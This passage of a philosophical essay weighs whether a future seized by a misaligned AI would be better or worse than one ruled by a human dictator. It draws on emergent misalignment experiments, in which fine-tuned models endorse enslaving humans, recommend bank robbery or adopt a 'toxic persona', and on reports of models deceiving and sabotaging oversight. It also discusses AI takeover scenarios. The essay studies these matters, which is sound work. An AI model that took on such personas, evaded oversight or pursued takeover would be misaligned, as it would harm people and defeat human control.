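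One of Barnett's critics replied that some humans became utilitarians partly because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. If AI systems lack these, their understanding of the word "wellbeing" gives little reason to expect them to pursue it. Barnett answered that AI systems probably will feel pleasure and pain, which also bears on whether their lives matter morally.

### The case that AI would care about human things

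Davidson expects an AI to pursue goals we can recognise because he thinks the world divides naturally into high-level categories that any capable learner will find. He considers the objection that an AI's values might become alien as it learned more, much as people a thousand years ago might have called God the only good and their descendants came to disagree. He replies that human rulers would learn more too, so their values could shift in the same way.

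Barnett goes further than Davidson by considering AI systems that do not share their makers' goals. He argues that these systems would still learn high-level moral concepts from human data, "even if not our exact preferences". He adds that most humans aren't utilitarians, so an AI wouldn't have to be very benevolent to match us. He thinks unaligned AI might be about as good as humanity by utilitarian standards, or better, but he calls its value highly unclear.

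This argument is about the average human, but the human in the ranking is someone who seized the world. If that person is worse than average, Barnett's bar is even lower.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, is more cautious about how human AI systems will be. He grants that they may well end up with strange drives, and quotes the private reasoning of an OpenAI model that kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions" while deciding whether to answer falsely. But he thinks people should count the evidence in both directions. Many took the hostile outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as evidence of an alien mind, but few of them took the rarity of such outbursts in later assistants as evidence against one.

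Carlsmith also argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI with strange motives need not behave badly. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, but they are reliable enough for many uses, even on images unlike those they were trained on. An AI assistant with strange motives might also be reliable enough.

His argument mainly defends AI that follows instructions and stays under control. It gives less comfort about an AI that has already escaped control, because by then its odd motives have failed in the way that matters. His separate point about that case is the most relevant to the ranking. He argues that making an AI fit to be an all-powerful dictator may be extremely hard, but making one that we would trust in that position more than any human may be much easier. He thinks today's assistants plausibly behave better than many ordinary people, but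 adds that behaving well in everyday life is different from being fit for unlimited power, which nobody has tested in an AI.

### Squirrels and the narrow target

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the opposite case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they respond to the idea that learning from human writing would lead an AI to care about the things humans care about with "Yes, but this doesn’t help much." They compare this to a million monkeys with typewriters. With someone correcting their typing errors, the monkeys are vastly more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare, but they still won't produce it.

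Their reason is that training selects for behaviour and leaves the motive to chance. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the site, illustrates this with squirrels. Natural selection favoured squirrels that survived the winter. The ideal squirrel would have understood winter and planned for it, but that takes a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to eat long before they could have evolved one. They evolved something simpler, an urge to hoard nuts, which served the same purpose as planning only in the conditions that produced it.

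The same thing could happen with kindness. Suppose developers reward a model whenever distressed users write back that they feel better. The developers want it to care about people, but the training could equally produce a drive to receive grateful messages. The two motives lead to the same conduct as long as helping people is the only way to get such messages. An AI in control of the world could get them more easily from machines built only to write them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that today's systems already show unintended drives, and mention chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic.

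Carlsmith replies to the comparison with evolution that no squirrel could have cared about spreading its genes, because no squirrel had the concept. A pretrained model does have concepts of kindness and honesty, so training can attach its motives to them directly. This makes the thank-you machine less likely than the squirrel, but it shows only that training could produce the right motive. The model also has a concept of gratitude, and the reward in the example fits gratitude slightly better.

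How narrow the target is depends on what one is aiming for. A critic of Barnett in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* offered a toy model. Imagine a million possible values that someone with human moral concepts could hold. Humanity holds a thousand of them, yours included, and gives each equal weight. An AI aligned with humanity then gives yours a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI draws its own set of S values at random from the million. The chance that it includes yours is S/1,000,000, and if it does, yours gets a weight of 1/S, so the expected weight is

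(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1/1,000,000.

On this model, sharing our concepts is worth almost nothing, since the unaligned AI is a thousand times worse by your standards. But this result assumes that the AI draws its values at random. If human data instead gives it a 10% chance of drawing from humanity's thousand and a 90% chance of drawing from the whole million, the expected weight rises to about 1/10,000, a tenth of what the aligned AI offers. If the chance of drawing from humanity's thousand is 50%, the expected weight is about half of what the aligned AI offers. The critic offered the model only to show why anyone would be reluctant to redraw values from scratch, and said that the size of the loss depends on how closely the old and new values correlate.

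In this model, a single human ruler draws his few values from humanity's thousand, so the expected weight he gives yours is also 1/1,000, though he may give them a great deal of weight or none. The model therefore favours him over the AI whenever the AI draws some of its values from outside the human range. However, it ignores how people who gain power differ from others, and it treats all values as equally harmless, though some human values are cruel.

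Barnett objected that the argument would also apply to future humans. The next generation will have different values too, and hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 or 1,000 years ago, yet few people regard the birth of children as a catastrophe. The critic answered that he expects future people's values to be closer to his than an AI's would be, because he shares far more background with them, though he would worry about a future generation that glorified war and slavery.

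### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Experiments can now test some of this. In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short course of extra training, called *fine-tuning*, on requests for help with Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, and on some questions it argued for enslaving humans. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as teaching material.

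Training on the flawed code did no damage when the code was presented as teaching material, so the model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would give such code to an unsuspecting user.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned models on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then asked each model 44 questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power did not count unless it was also malicious. Training on wrong answers in any subject produced broad misalignment, and subtly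 wrong answers produced slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. For example, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The earlier experiments had trained models on full written answers, which might have taught them a bad character. A reward is only a number and could hardly do that, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it drew on something already in the model. Some of the misaligned models referred in their written reasoning to playing a "bad boy persona".

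The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder* to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, or *features*, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled the misconduct, and they named the strongest the "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the normal model, the model became malicious, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, the misconduct subsided. This is the kind of evidence needed to distinguish knowing from caring, because changing a representation inside the model changed what the model did.

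Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the work on four open models and asked where such characters come from. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, asked it eight open questions 30 times each, and had another model grade the 240 answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most one in 240 after harmless training on the same subjects.

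Vetter and colleagues then strengthened individual features in healthy models. Strengthening one that responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode made 62% of a Gemma model's answers misaligned, far more than harmful training had. Strengthening another produced declarations such as "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Most of the effective features related to gaining power and control. They had picked their candidates partly because the descriptions sounded sinister, which could make the result look more human than it is. But when they strengthened random features in three of the models, the average misalignment rate was at most 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for the features they had picked.

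They also searched a million web documents, a stand-in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data, for texts that activated the harmful features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm, so the models had apparently learned harmful behavior from human writing.

When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written documents about villains, the models did not reliably misbehave, but they did after fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same material. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that training on natural human writing caused broad misconduct only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. A model seems to learn how villains behave from human text, but to act like one only when training has it answer as one.

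### How firmly the good character holds

If a model's misconduct comes from a character it plays, its good conduct probably does too. *The Assistant Axis* compares the internal activity of several models while they play the assistant and while they play other characters. Across the models, the characters differ mainly in, roughly, how close they are to the assistant. The helpful assistant is thus one of many characters a model can play, and the open question is how reliably the model stays in that character.

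A little training can shift a model's values in either direction. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. This result supports both the hope that alignment is easy and the fear that it is shallow. As far as anyone knows, a human ruler would not lose his attachment to his children after a few thousand bad examples or regain it after 200 good ones.

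The best-known evidence that models have values of their own, beyond any role they are playing, comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They asked models many separate questions about which outcomes they preferred and checked whether the answers were consistent. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, a rule that random choices would often break. The models' answers were highly coherent, and larger models were more coherent than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models already have value systems in a meaningful sense. Some of their findings are unattractive, including models that valued themselves above humans and models whose preferences opposed those of specific individuals.

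Critics of this kind of research object that a model's choices can depend on the wording of the question and on whether it may answer that it has no preference. Coherent answers also don't prove that the preferences guide conduct, since a novelist can give consistent answers on behalf of a character. Nor does coherence favor either side of the ranking, because a thoroughly consistent set of values could be excellent or could give no weight to anyone's happiness. The result does undermine the idea that models are only jumbles of text with no stable leanings, which would have made the question of their values pointless.

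### An AI misaligned enough to take over

None of these models had tried to take over anything. The AI in the ranking has tried to, which is evidence that its training went wrong, though perhaps its respect for human control was affected more than its other goals. The experiments suggest three ways such an AI might have turned out.

| The AI that takes over | What it might keep of the shared core | Human spite | Value of its future |
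|---|---|---|---|
| Driven by tasks | Something like curiosity and pride in good work | Little reason for it | Near 0 |
| Partly trained in kindness | Concern for others, perhaps distorted | Little reason for it | Above 0, possibly well above |
| Playing a villain | Love of power and admiration | Plausible | Possibly below 0 |

Davidson expects automated tasks to give an AI drives such as a keen desire to solve difficult and important problems and a liking for well-organised code. These drives resemble the parts of the shared core that mainly benefit oneself, such as curiosity and a taste for beauty, but they leave out attachment. An AI with these drives could spend the whole future on wonderful mathematics without wanting anyone else to exist.

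Training an AI to be kind would give it values that differ from human ones and are in one respect better than those most human rulers start with. Cross-cultural evidence shows that people everywhere care for relatives and allies, but the evidence that they care as much for strangers is much weaker. An assistant's training consists almost entirely of helping strangers. If even a fraction of that survived, a misaligned AI might treat people in general more generously than a dictator who loved only his household. It might still not want to create new people, since its training rewards it for helping whoever asks. One of Barnett's critics, commenting on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, also expected current methods to produce AI systems that care about causing certain outcomes and not about their own experiences. Such systems wouldn't fill the universe with happy copies of themselves,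 as a selfish human might.

The same critic warned that a partial match in values can lose most of the value. Two minds that both want to maximise good experiences may disagree about which experiences are best, and each could easily judge the other's choices a hundred times less valuable for the same computing power. An AI with slightly wrong tastes would then produce a future worth 0.01. A human ruler who created good lives only as a by-product of pursuing his own wants would probably do no better.

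#### Whether it would lack spite

Davidson's argument depends heavily on his claim that AI is less likely than humans to act from sadism or revenge, because cruelty is what pushes a future's value below 0. A good reason to believe the claim is that revenge helped our ancestors by deterring people who might wrong them, while developers have no comparable reason to reward an AI for making anyone suffer.

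But Davidson's case has a tension, because he writes that an AI with alien values wouldn't be sadistic and also that he doesn't expect AI to have alien values. The more an AI's motives are built out of human concepts, the less we can assume that they exclude the nasty ones. He relies on developers to keep these out of the training, but emergent misalignment shows that a model trained on bad car advice can acquire a malicious character without anyone intending it.

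Spite could also arise in other ways. Automated training includes games, and a system that wins by defeating others might come to value their defeat, as some participants in the baseball debate thought people do. Carlsmith points out that an AI with a human-like character would be in a situation that a human would find deeply disturbing, because its makers can retrain it, copy it and shut it down. He doesn't predict revenge, but a model trained on thousands of stories about prisoners and slaves has learned that a human character in that position might want it.

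Two findings make a spiteful takeover less likely. First, the malicious models in these experiments were easy to spot. They recommended bank robbery to anyone who asked, and a developer would notice that long before the system had a chance at power. An AI that takes over must have seemed acceptable for some time. Second, Wang and colleagues studied a more realistic failure, in which models learn to cheat on real coding tasks, and found no broad malice, only more deception and more sabotage of oversight. An AI with roughly these traits could seize power without hating anyone. It might do enormous harm in pursuit of a score, but it would have no interest in whether anyone suffered.

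An AI without spite could still be cruel as a means to an end, as the Russian landowners were. It might run painful experiments, or threaten to hurt people to get something from others who cared about them. But an AI with complete control would have little need for either.

Even a small share of villains would matter a great deal to the average, however. Suppose that 70% of AI takeovers leave the universe empty, worth 0, that 25% keep enough kindness for a future worth 0.1, and that 5% come from a malicious character who produces a future worth −1. The average is

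0.25 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.025.

With these invented figures, the average value becomes negative once villains account for more than 2.5% of takeovers. The threshold for the human ruler in the earlier example was one in eleven (about 9%), because nearly all his other futures had positive value. If the partly kind AI created a future worth 0.5, which is consistent with Davidson's phrase "large amounts of value", the threshold for AI would rise to 12.5%.

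A malicious AI could also do more harm than a malicious human. A sadistic ruler's victims may be limited to the number he can watch. An AI running as billions of copies has no such limit, and if the copies shared the character of a fictional tyrant who wants the whole world to submit, the cruelty would grow with the resources available. But the malicious characters seen in experiments are much less developed. Some of the malicious answers that Vetter and colleagues elicited came with disclaimers that the plans were only hypothetical, and at most about a third of the answers were misaligned after harmful training alone. No experiment has tested whether a system could hold such a role steadily for years while reflecting on it and becoming more intelligent.

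## The view of ethics the ranking depends on

Most people would consider an AI a poor heir to humanity if it spent the whole future on mathematics, with no music and nobody to love. Whether that future would be worse than one belonging to a vain ruler and his courtiers depends on what makes a future good. According to the ranking's fifth premise, good lives make a future good, and according to the fourth, a misaligned AI would create such lives only by accident. Ethical theories differ on which lives are good and whether machines could have them.

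Philosophers also disagree about where value comes from. *Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, much as 7 is prime. *Anti-realists* deny this. Many of them are *subjectivists*, who hold that a thing's value depends on what some person or group wants, or would want after careful reflection.

### Value as what people would endorse

If value is whatever we would endorse on reflection, closeness to human psychology counts directly, because a ruler who starts with wants like ours is more likely to create a future we would approve of. Habryka doesn't have to prove that friendship and beauty matter from a neutral point of view.

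The American philosopher Sharon Street supplies much of the theory behind this picture. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she asks realists why moral beliefs shaped by natural selection should match truths that hold independently of us. If selection was unrelated to those truths, our beliefs would match them only by coincidence. Realists could answer that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, but Street finds it simpler to say that people who cared for their children left more descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel it right to kill other men's children. Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things.

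The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Street replied in 2009 that a perfectly consistent agent could have this attitude, and that it seems mad to us because evolution would hardly ever produce it. She also accepts that there could be a perfectly consistent Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer. He would have no reason to stop, though everyone else would have plenty of reason to stop him.

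The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) disputes her reading of the case but repeats her point that if the man's indifference vanishes at midnight on Monday, his earlier and later selves are in effect in conflict. A ruler who fixes his values so that a wiser later self can never change them creates the same kind of conflict.

Street's view supports the fourth premise. Evolution did not shape AI, so an AI might consistently want something as strange as the Tuesday man does, and greater intelligence wouldn't change that. But the view also limits the ranking, because it doesn't guarantee that reflection would make a cruel human ruler like Caligula kinder. A subjectivist who accepts the ranking has to rely on what rulers already want.

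### Moral facts that hold for any mind

Under realism, being human helps only if it makes a ruler better at finding the moral truth or more willing to act on it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI could do better at both. Developers build AI with moral aims, whereas evolution shaped humans without any, so there is no obvious limit to how honest or compassionate an AI might become. AI could also think harder about questions that philosophers have failed to settle.

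One such question is when an extra life makes the world better. *Totalism* adds up everyone's welfare, so any life worth living improves the total. *Critical-level* theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the best world according to either theory might be nearly worthless, or even bad, according to the other. People who learned that the best world contained a vast number of lives barely worth living would probably refuse to build it, even if the argument for it were sound.

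Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the best, the right values guide everything. In the second, decisions follow a compromise among reasonable theories, such as a parliament whose seats are allocated in proportion to the views people would reach on reflection. In the third, which the blogger expects if humans stay in charge, no particular values guide the use of resources. The blogger guesses that each future is worth less than a tenth of the one before, which puts the human-run future below 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.

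Taken at face value, these guesses would easily reverse the ranking. A misaligned AI with a 1% chance of finding and following the right values would match the human-run future even if it left the universe empty the other 99% of the time. But Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend that gamble. The essay's conditions for handing over power include strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, which rules out an AI that seizes the world. The AI must also be willing to change its mind and have a good record on smaller decisions, such as running a company.

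Knowing what is right may also not be enough to make a ruler do it. Forethought distinguishes *internalists*, who think that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive not to do it, from *externalists*, who think someone could believe it and not care. On the externalist view, a ruler could accept the correct morality without changing how he acts. On the internalist view, he could avoid the motive by not finding out what is right, as people avoid lectures about what they owe to charity.

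A misaligned AI could also understand a value without acting on it, so moral realism reverses the ranking only if the AI would act on moral truths more readily than the ruler would.

### Whether informed people converge on the good

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and would be strongly motivated to pursue it. This test bears on both realism and subjectivism. It requires people to want whatever is good, even before they know what that is. Someone who helps the poor because she thinks it is best, but would carry on if she learned that something else was better, doesn't have this motive.

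If people passed this test, even a world dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. The dictator would discover what was valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in bringing it about. Forethought reports that a surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this. But each of the three steps could fail, and a ruler with an even chance at each would have a one in eight chance of completing all three.

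Forethought doubts that people would converge even in good conditions. Most of us now agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support the same hospital. If they could redesign minds, the first might create beings in uniform bliss with hardly any wants, an outcome the second would consider close to worthless.

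Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Nobody could put such pressure on an unchallengeable ruler. Past moral progress often came from people who campaigned for themselves, which chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do. Designers could even make digital servants that never complain.

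Wise AI advisers might not solve the problem. Politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook and then ask them how to act on it. Forethought also gives the example of a man buying his partner a birthday present. He may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he would think a stranger had just as strong a claim to the money, but he will probably buy the present anyway.

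Reflection might also drive people apart. Forethought pictures it as a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start from the same spot are still close after 10 metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. Suppose that a ruler's values start 10 metres from yours and an AI's start 1,000 metres away, and that all of you then take one-metre steps in random directions. After n steps each, the typical distance between two walkers who began d metres apart is

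√(d² + 2n).

After 10,000 steps, the ruler is about 142 metres from you and the AI about 1,010. After 100 million steps, the distances are about 14,142 and 14,177 metres, so the ruler's head start has almost disappeared.

Real reflection may be less aimless than this. If love for his children pulled the ruler back whenever he strayed, he would stay fairly close to where he started, and so to where we start. The ranking depends on something like this being true.

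Forethought sets out three possibilities: almost nobody converges, humans converge with one another while AI systems and aliens generally do not, or a good share of all three converge. The middle possibility suits the ranking best, but Forethought finds it the hardest to defend. If the best futures are a tiny fraction of possible futures, shared human preferences are "extremely underpowered" for guiding everyone to them. Something outside human nature would have to guide them, such as better arguments for the true view, and those arguments might persuade an AI as well.

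This reasoning assumes that the target is tiny. People who would be content with a common-sense utopia can keep the middle possibility, because humans would only have to agree that everyone should be free and happy. If the target is tiny, concentrated power makes it harder to hit. Suppose one person in a million would find the right view and act on it. A world that shared power among eight billion people would include about 8,000 such people, who could bargain for some of the resources, while a single ruler would have a one in a million chance of being such a person.

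### A small court and a large AI civilisation

The ranking also depends on the theory of what makes a life go well. Suppose a human ruler leaves a court of 10,000 people who love, quarrel, make music and depend on his favour, while a misaligned AI leaves a trillion minds that delight in discovery and difficult work but have no love and no art. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Good | Typical person at the court | Typical mind in the AI civilisation |
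|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Knowledge | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Achievement | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Love | 0.7 | 0 |
| Art | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Product of the five | 0.05 | 0 |

For *hedonists*, who think that only pleasure and pain matter, only the first row counts. The AI civilisation contains 900 billion units of pleasure and the court 6,000, a ratio of 150 million to one. To prefer the court, a hedonist would have to think that the chance of the AI minds having any experiences was below one in 150 million. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to be that sure machines lack it, so the argument need not rely on the tiny probabilities that many philosophers distrust.

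On a preference-based theory, a life goes well if people get what they want. The AI minds want to solve problems and do solve them, and they lose nothing by lacking love if they never wanted it. The courtiers all want the ruler's favour, and they can't all have it. The AI civilisation therefore probably ranks higher again, and on some versions of the theory its minds don't need to be conscious. But these theories can make value suspiciously easy to create, because an AI could fill a galaxy with minds whose only wish, that two and two make four, is always satisfied.

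Some preference theorists avoid this by counting only people who already exist. They would judge each takeover by how it treated the roughly eight billion people alive today. A ruler who kept 10,000 people alive and killed the rest would do terribly on this view, perhaps worse than an AI that let most people live out their lives on Earth.

Under plural theories, which include several goods, the ranking depends on how the goods combine. If we average them, each courtier's life is slightly better than each AI life, but a trillion AI lives still add up to far more value than the court. If we multiply them, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model of a good future, an AI life without love or art is worth nothing, and no number of such lives can equal the court. The ranking fits this multiplicative theory best, but the theory also implies that a solitary human mathematician with no interest in art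 has a worthless life, which few people would accept.

Critical-level theories can produce even sharper reversals. If the threshold is 0.56 and we use the average scores, the court is worth 10,000 × (0.58 − 0.56) = 200. The AI civilisation is worth a trillion × (0.54 − 0.56) = −20 billion, which is far worse than an empty universe. If the threshold is 0.5, the AI civilisation is worth 40 billion and the court 800.

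The AI's trillion minds largely determine the rankings in this example. If the ruler also created a trillion lives, the hedonist would still favour the AI, but the plural theorist who averages would narrowly favour the ruler. If the AI created no minds, nearly every theory here would favour the ruler, provided life at his court was good. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many people a ruler would want and what an AI would want to build.

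### What AI minds are owed

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* attributes much of the pessimism about AI-run futures to the stock image of a *paperclip maximizer*, an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Barnett inferred from a Twitter poll that this image influences many people in the effective altruism movement. The poll is weak evidence, but the image does leave out the possibility that the AI's own life could be worth living.

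The moral worth of an AI's life is separate from the worth of its goals, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano stresses in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). A conscious AI might deserve protection from cruelty even if its plans for the galaxies were worthless. Christiano worries that compassionate people will go from caring about an AI to approving of whatever it chooses. The danger is greater because developers can train a system to seem sympathetic.

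The suffering of AI minds could also count against an AI-run future. Pain helps animals avoid harm, and a superintelligence might build worker minds that feel pain if that were an efficient way to control them. An AI without malice could then run a universe full of suffering because it didn't care whether those minds suffered.

The same worry applies to a human ruler, whose power rests on obedient AI. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and leaving them unaligned. Such a system may have a claim not to be someone's tool, which is what the ruler needs it to be. Davidson and colleagues expect an AI company to be able to run a million to ten billion copies. If those copies were conscious, a court of 10,000 happy people could rest on the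 labour of far more minds that had no say in anything.

### Loyalty to humanity

Many people would side with a human ruler for the simpler reason that he is one of us. Christiano and the British philosopher Bernard Williams disagree about how much this reason should count.

Christiano starts from the golden rule. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth cheat the people of Alpha Centauri, for much the same reasons that one country shouldn't cheat another. An unaligned AI might be in a similar position, except that we got here first and can decide whether it ever exists. He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

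To show that some unaligned AI could pass, Christiano imagines simulating an Earth-like planet until a civilisation evolves, then giving that civilisation control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, they would only have swapped planets, which seems better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. To stop selfish civilisations from benefiting, the simulators would hand over control only to a civilisation that would have done the same for others. Christiano concedes that the scheme is wildly impractical, but it suggests that a successor produced by a history like ours can be good without being human or sharing our exact tastes.

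Today's AI systems have a very different history, and Christiano doesn't assume they would pass his test. He thinks comparing AI to the companies we create is as accurate as comparing it to the children we raise, and an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe might be worth little. He guessed, very tentatively, that the flourishing of unaligned AI could make up about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it. Few of the human rulers in the ranking would do better on his test. A ruler who produced a future worth 0.02, the estimate based on billionaires' giving, would fall far short of both 0.9 and 0.25.

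Christiano still prefers aligned AI, mainly because it would leave people free to think longer before doing anything irreversible. If a few humans ruled, only they would have that freedom. They could use it to hand power back, which most misaligned AI systems probably wouldn't do, but everyone else would depend on their decision.

Williams thought that people need no such test to justify favouring humans. In a lecture published after his death as *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant, but that they are important to us. If we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without checking how rational or self-aware they are, and "it's a human being" is a reason on its own.

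Critics call this *speciesism*, by analogy with racism. Williams answers that racists who had to defend themselves gave further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, because race alone didn't look like a reason. He thinks loyalty to humanity doesn't need further reasons of this kind. He also attacks the ideal of an impartial observer who feels all the suffering in the world equally, saying that anyone who truly felt it for a moment would want to destroy the planet.

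His last example resembles an AI takeover. Kind, reasonable aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies arrive on Earth. They propose to painlessly remove some of our peculiarities, because they have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams argues that if we tried to judge the dispute by principles any rational being could share, we might have to accept even our own removal. He thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

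There are good objections to this. Teaching notes from the College of Charleston, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, include the objection that people wouldn't make the same effort to rescue someone in a permanent vegetative state, so an individual's qualities do matter. Another is the question of why loyalty to a species should need no justification when loyalty to a race does. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, by the philosopher Christopher Grau, defends Williams against similar objections from Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer, including that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams underestimated how much favoring one's own species resembles racism.

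Even someone persuaded by Williams has no clear reason to side with a tyrant. The resisters in his story object to losing their independence, which a human ruler could take from them as thoroughly as the aliens could. Loyalty to humanity supports the ranking best when the AI would wipe people out and the ruler would let them run their own lives.

### Domination as a wrong in itself

A ruler who made everyone happy could still stop whenever he liked. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit in *Republicanism* (1997), say that a person suffers *domination* when someone has unchecked power over them, even if he never uses it. A kind master therefore still dominates his slave. On this view, everyone ruled by a few humans suffers a serious wrong, even the grandchildren a ruler loves.

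One way to include domination in the ranking is to count it as a harm in each life. If a life would otherwise be worth w and domination takes away d, then n people are worth n × (w − d). A ruler who hates particular enemies harms a limited number of people, but the number harmed by domination grows with the population. If w is 0.6 and d is 0.5, each additional subject still makes the future better, but if d is 0.7, each one makes it worse, even if they are happy. An AI that killed everyone would commit a monstrous wrong but leave nobody to dominate, while an AI that kept humans as we keep pandas would dominate them as a human ruler would.

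Domination may also be wrong for reasons that adding up the value of outcomes leaves out. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, even though more people would survive. Similarly, someone could accept that a future ruled by a dictator would be better than one ruled by an AI and still think it wrong to help the dictator take power. On this view, the ranking of outcomes would be true, but that wouldn't make it permissible to act on it.

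Carlsmith discusses a related fear in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis imagined an age that could design the values of all its descendants and warned that this would mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men". He compared the old kind of teacher to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly, and the new kind to a poultry-keeper, who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. Carlsmith finds the book sloppy in places but takes the fear seriously. He adds that it applies to democracies as well as dictators, because a democratic decision by one generation would still let a tiny share of all the people who will ever live fix the values of the rest.

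Bentham's Bulldog replies that on several plausible views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. Representative democracy already hands decisions to other people, and a human-run future might deny a voice to a far larger number of digital minds. The comparison with democracy is weak in one respect, because voters can remove their representatives but nobody could remove the ruler or the AI.

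### Which theories support the ranking

The verdicts below assume that the human ruler leaves at least some people with lives worth living.

| View | Effect on the ranking | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism, if humans stay close on reflection | Supports it | The ruler's wants must include other people's flourishing |
| Plural theory on which love and art are essential | Supports it | Whether a life without them can really be worth nothing |
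| Loyalty to humanity | Supports it if the AI would end human life | Whether the ruler leaves people any independence |
| Hedonism, if the AI creates many happy minds | Reverses it when the ruler keeps a small court | Whether the AI minds are conscious |
| Realism, if the AI would act on moral truths and the ruler would not | Reverses it | What moves each of them |
| Domination as a harm greater than the good in each life | Reverses it if the AI leaves nobody to dominate | How the harm compares with the good |
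| Realism, if humans and AI would converge equally | Leaves it open | Who is more willing to reflect and change course |
| Subjectivism, if reflection drives everyone apart | Leaves it open | How narrow a range of futures counts as good |
| Preference-based theories | Leave it open | Which preferences count, and whose |
| Critical-level theories | Leave it open | Where the threshold lies |
| Domination as a limit on what people may do | Leaves the ranking of outcomes open | It forbids helping the ruler even if his future would be better |
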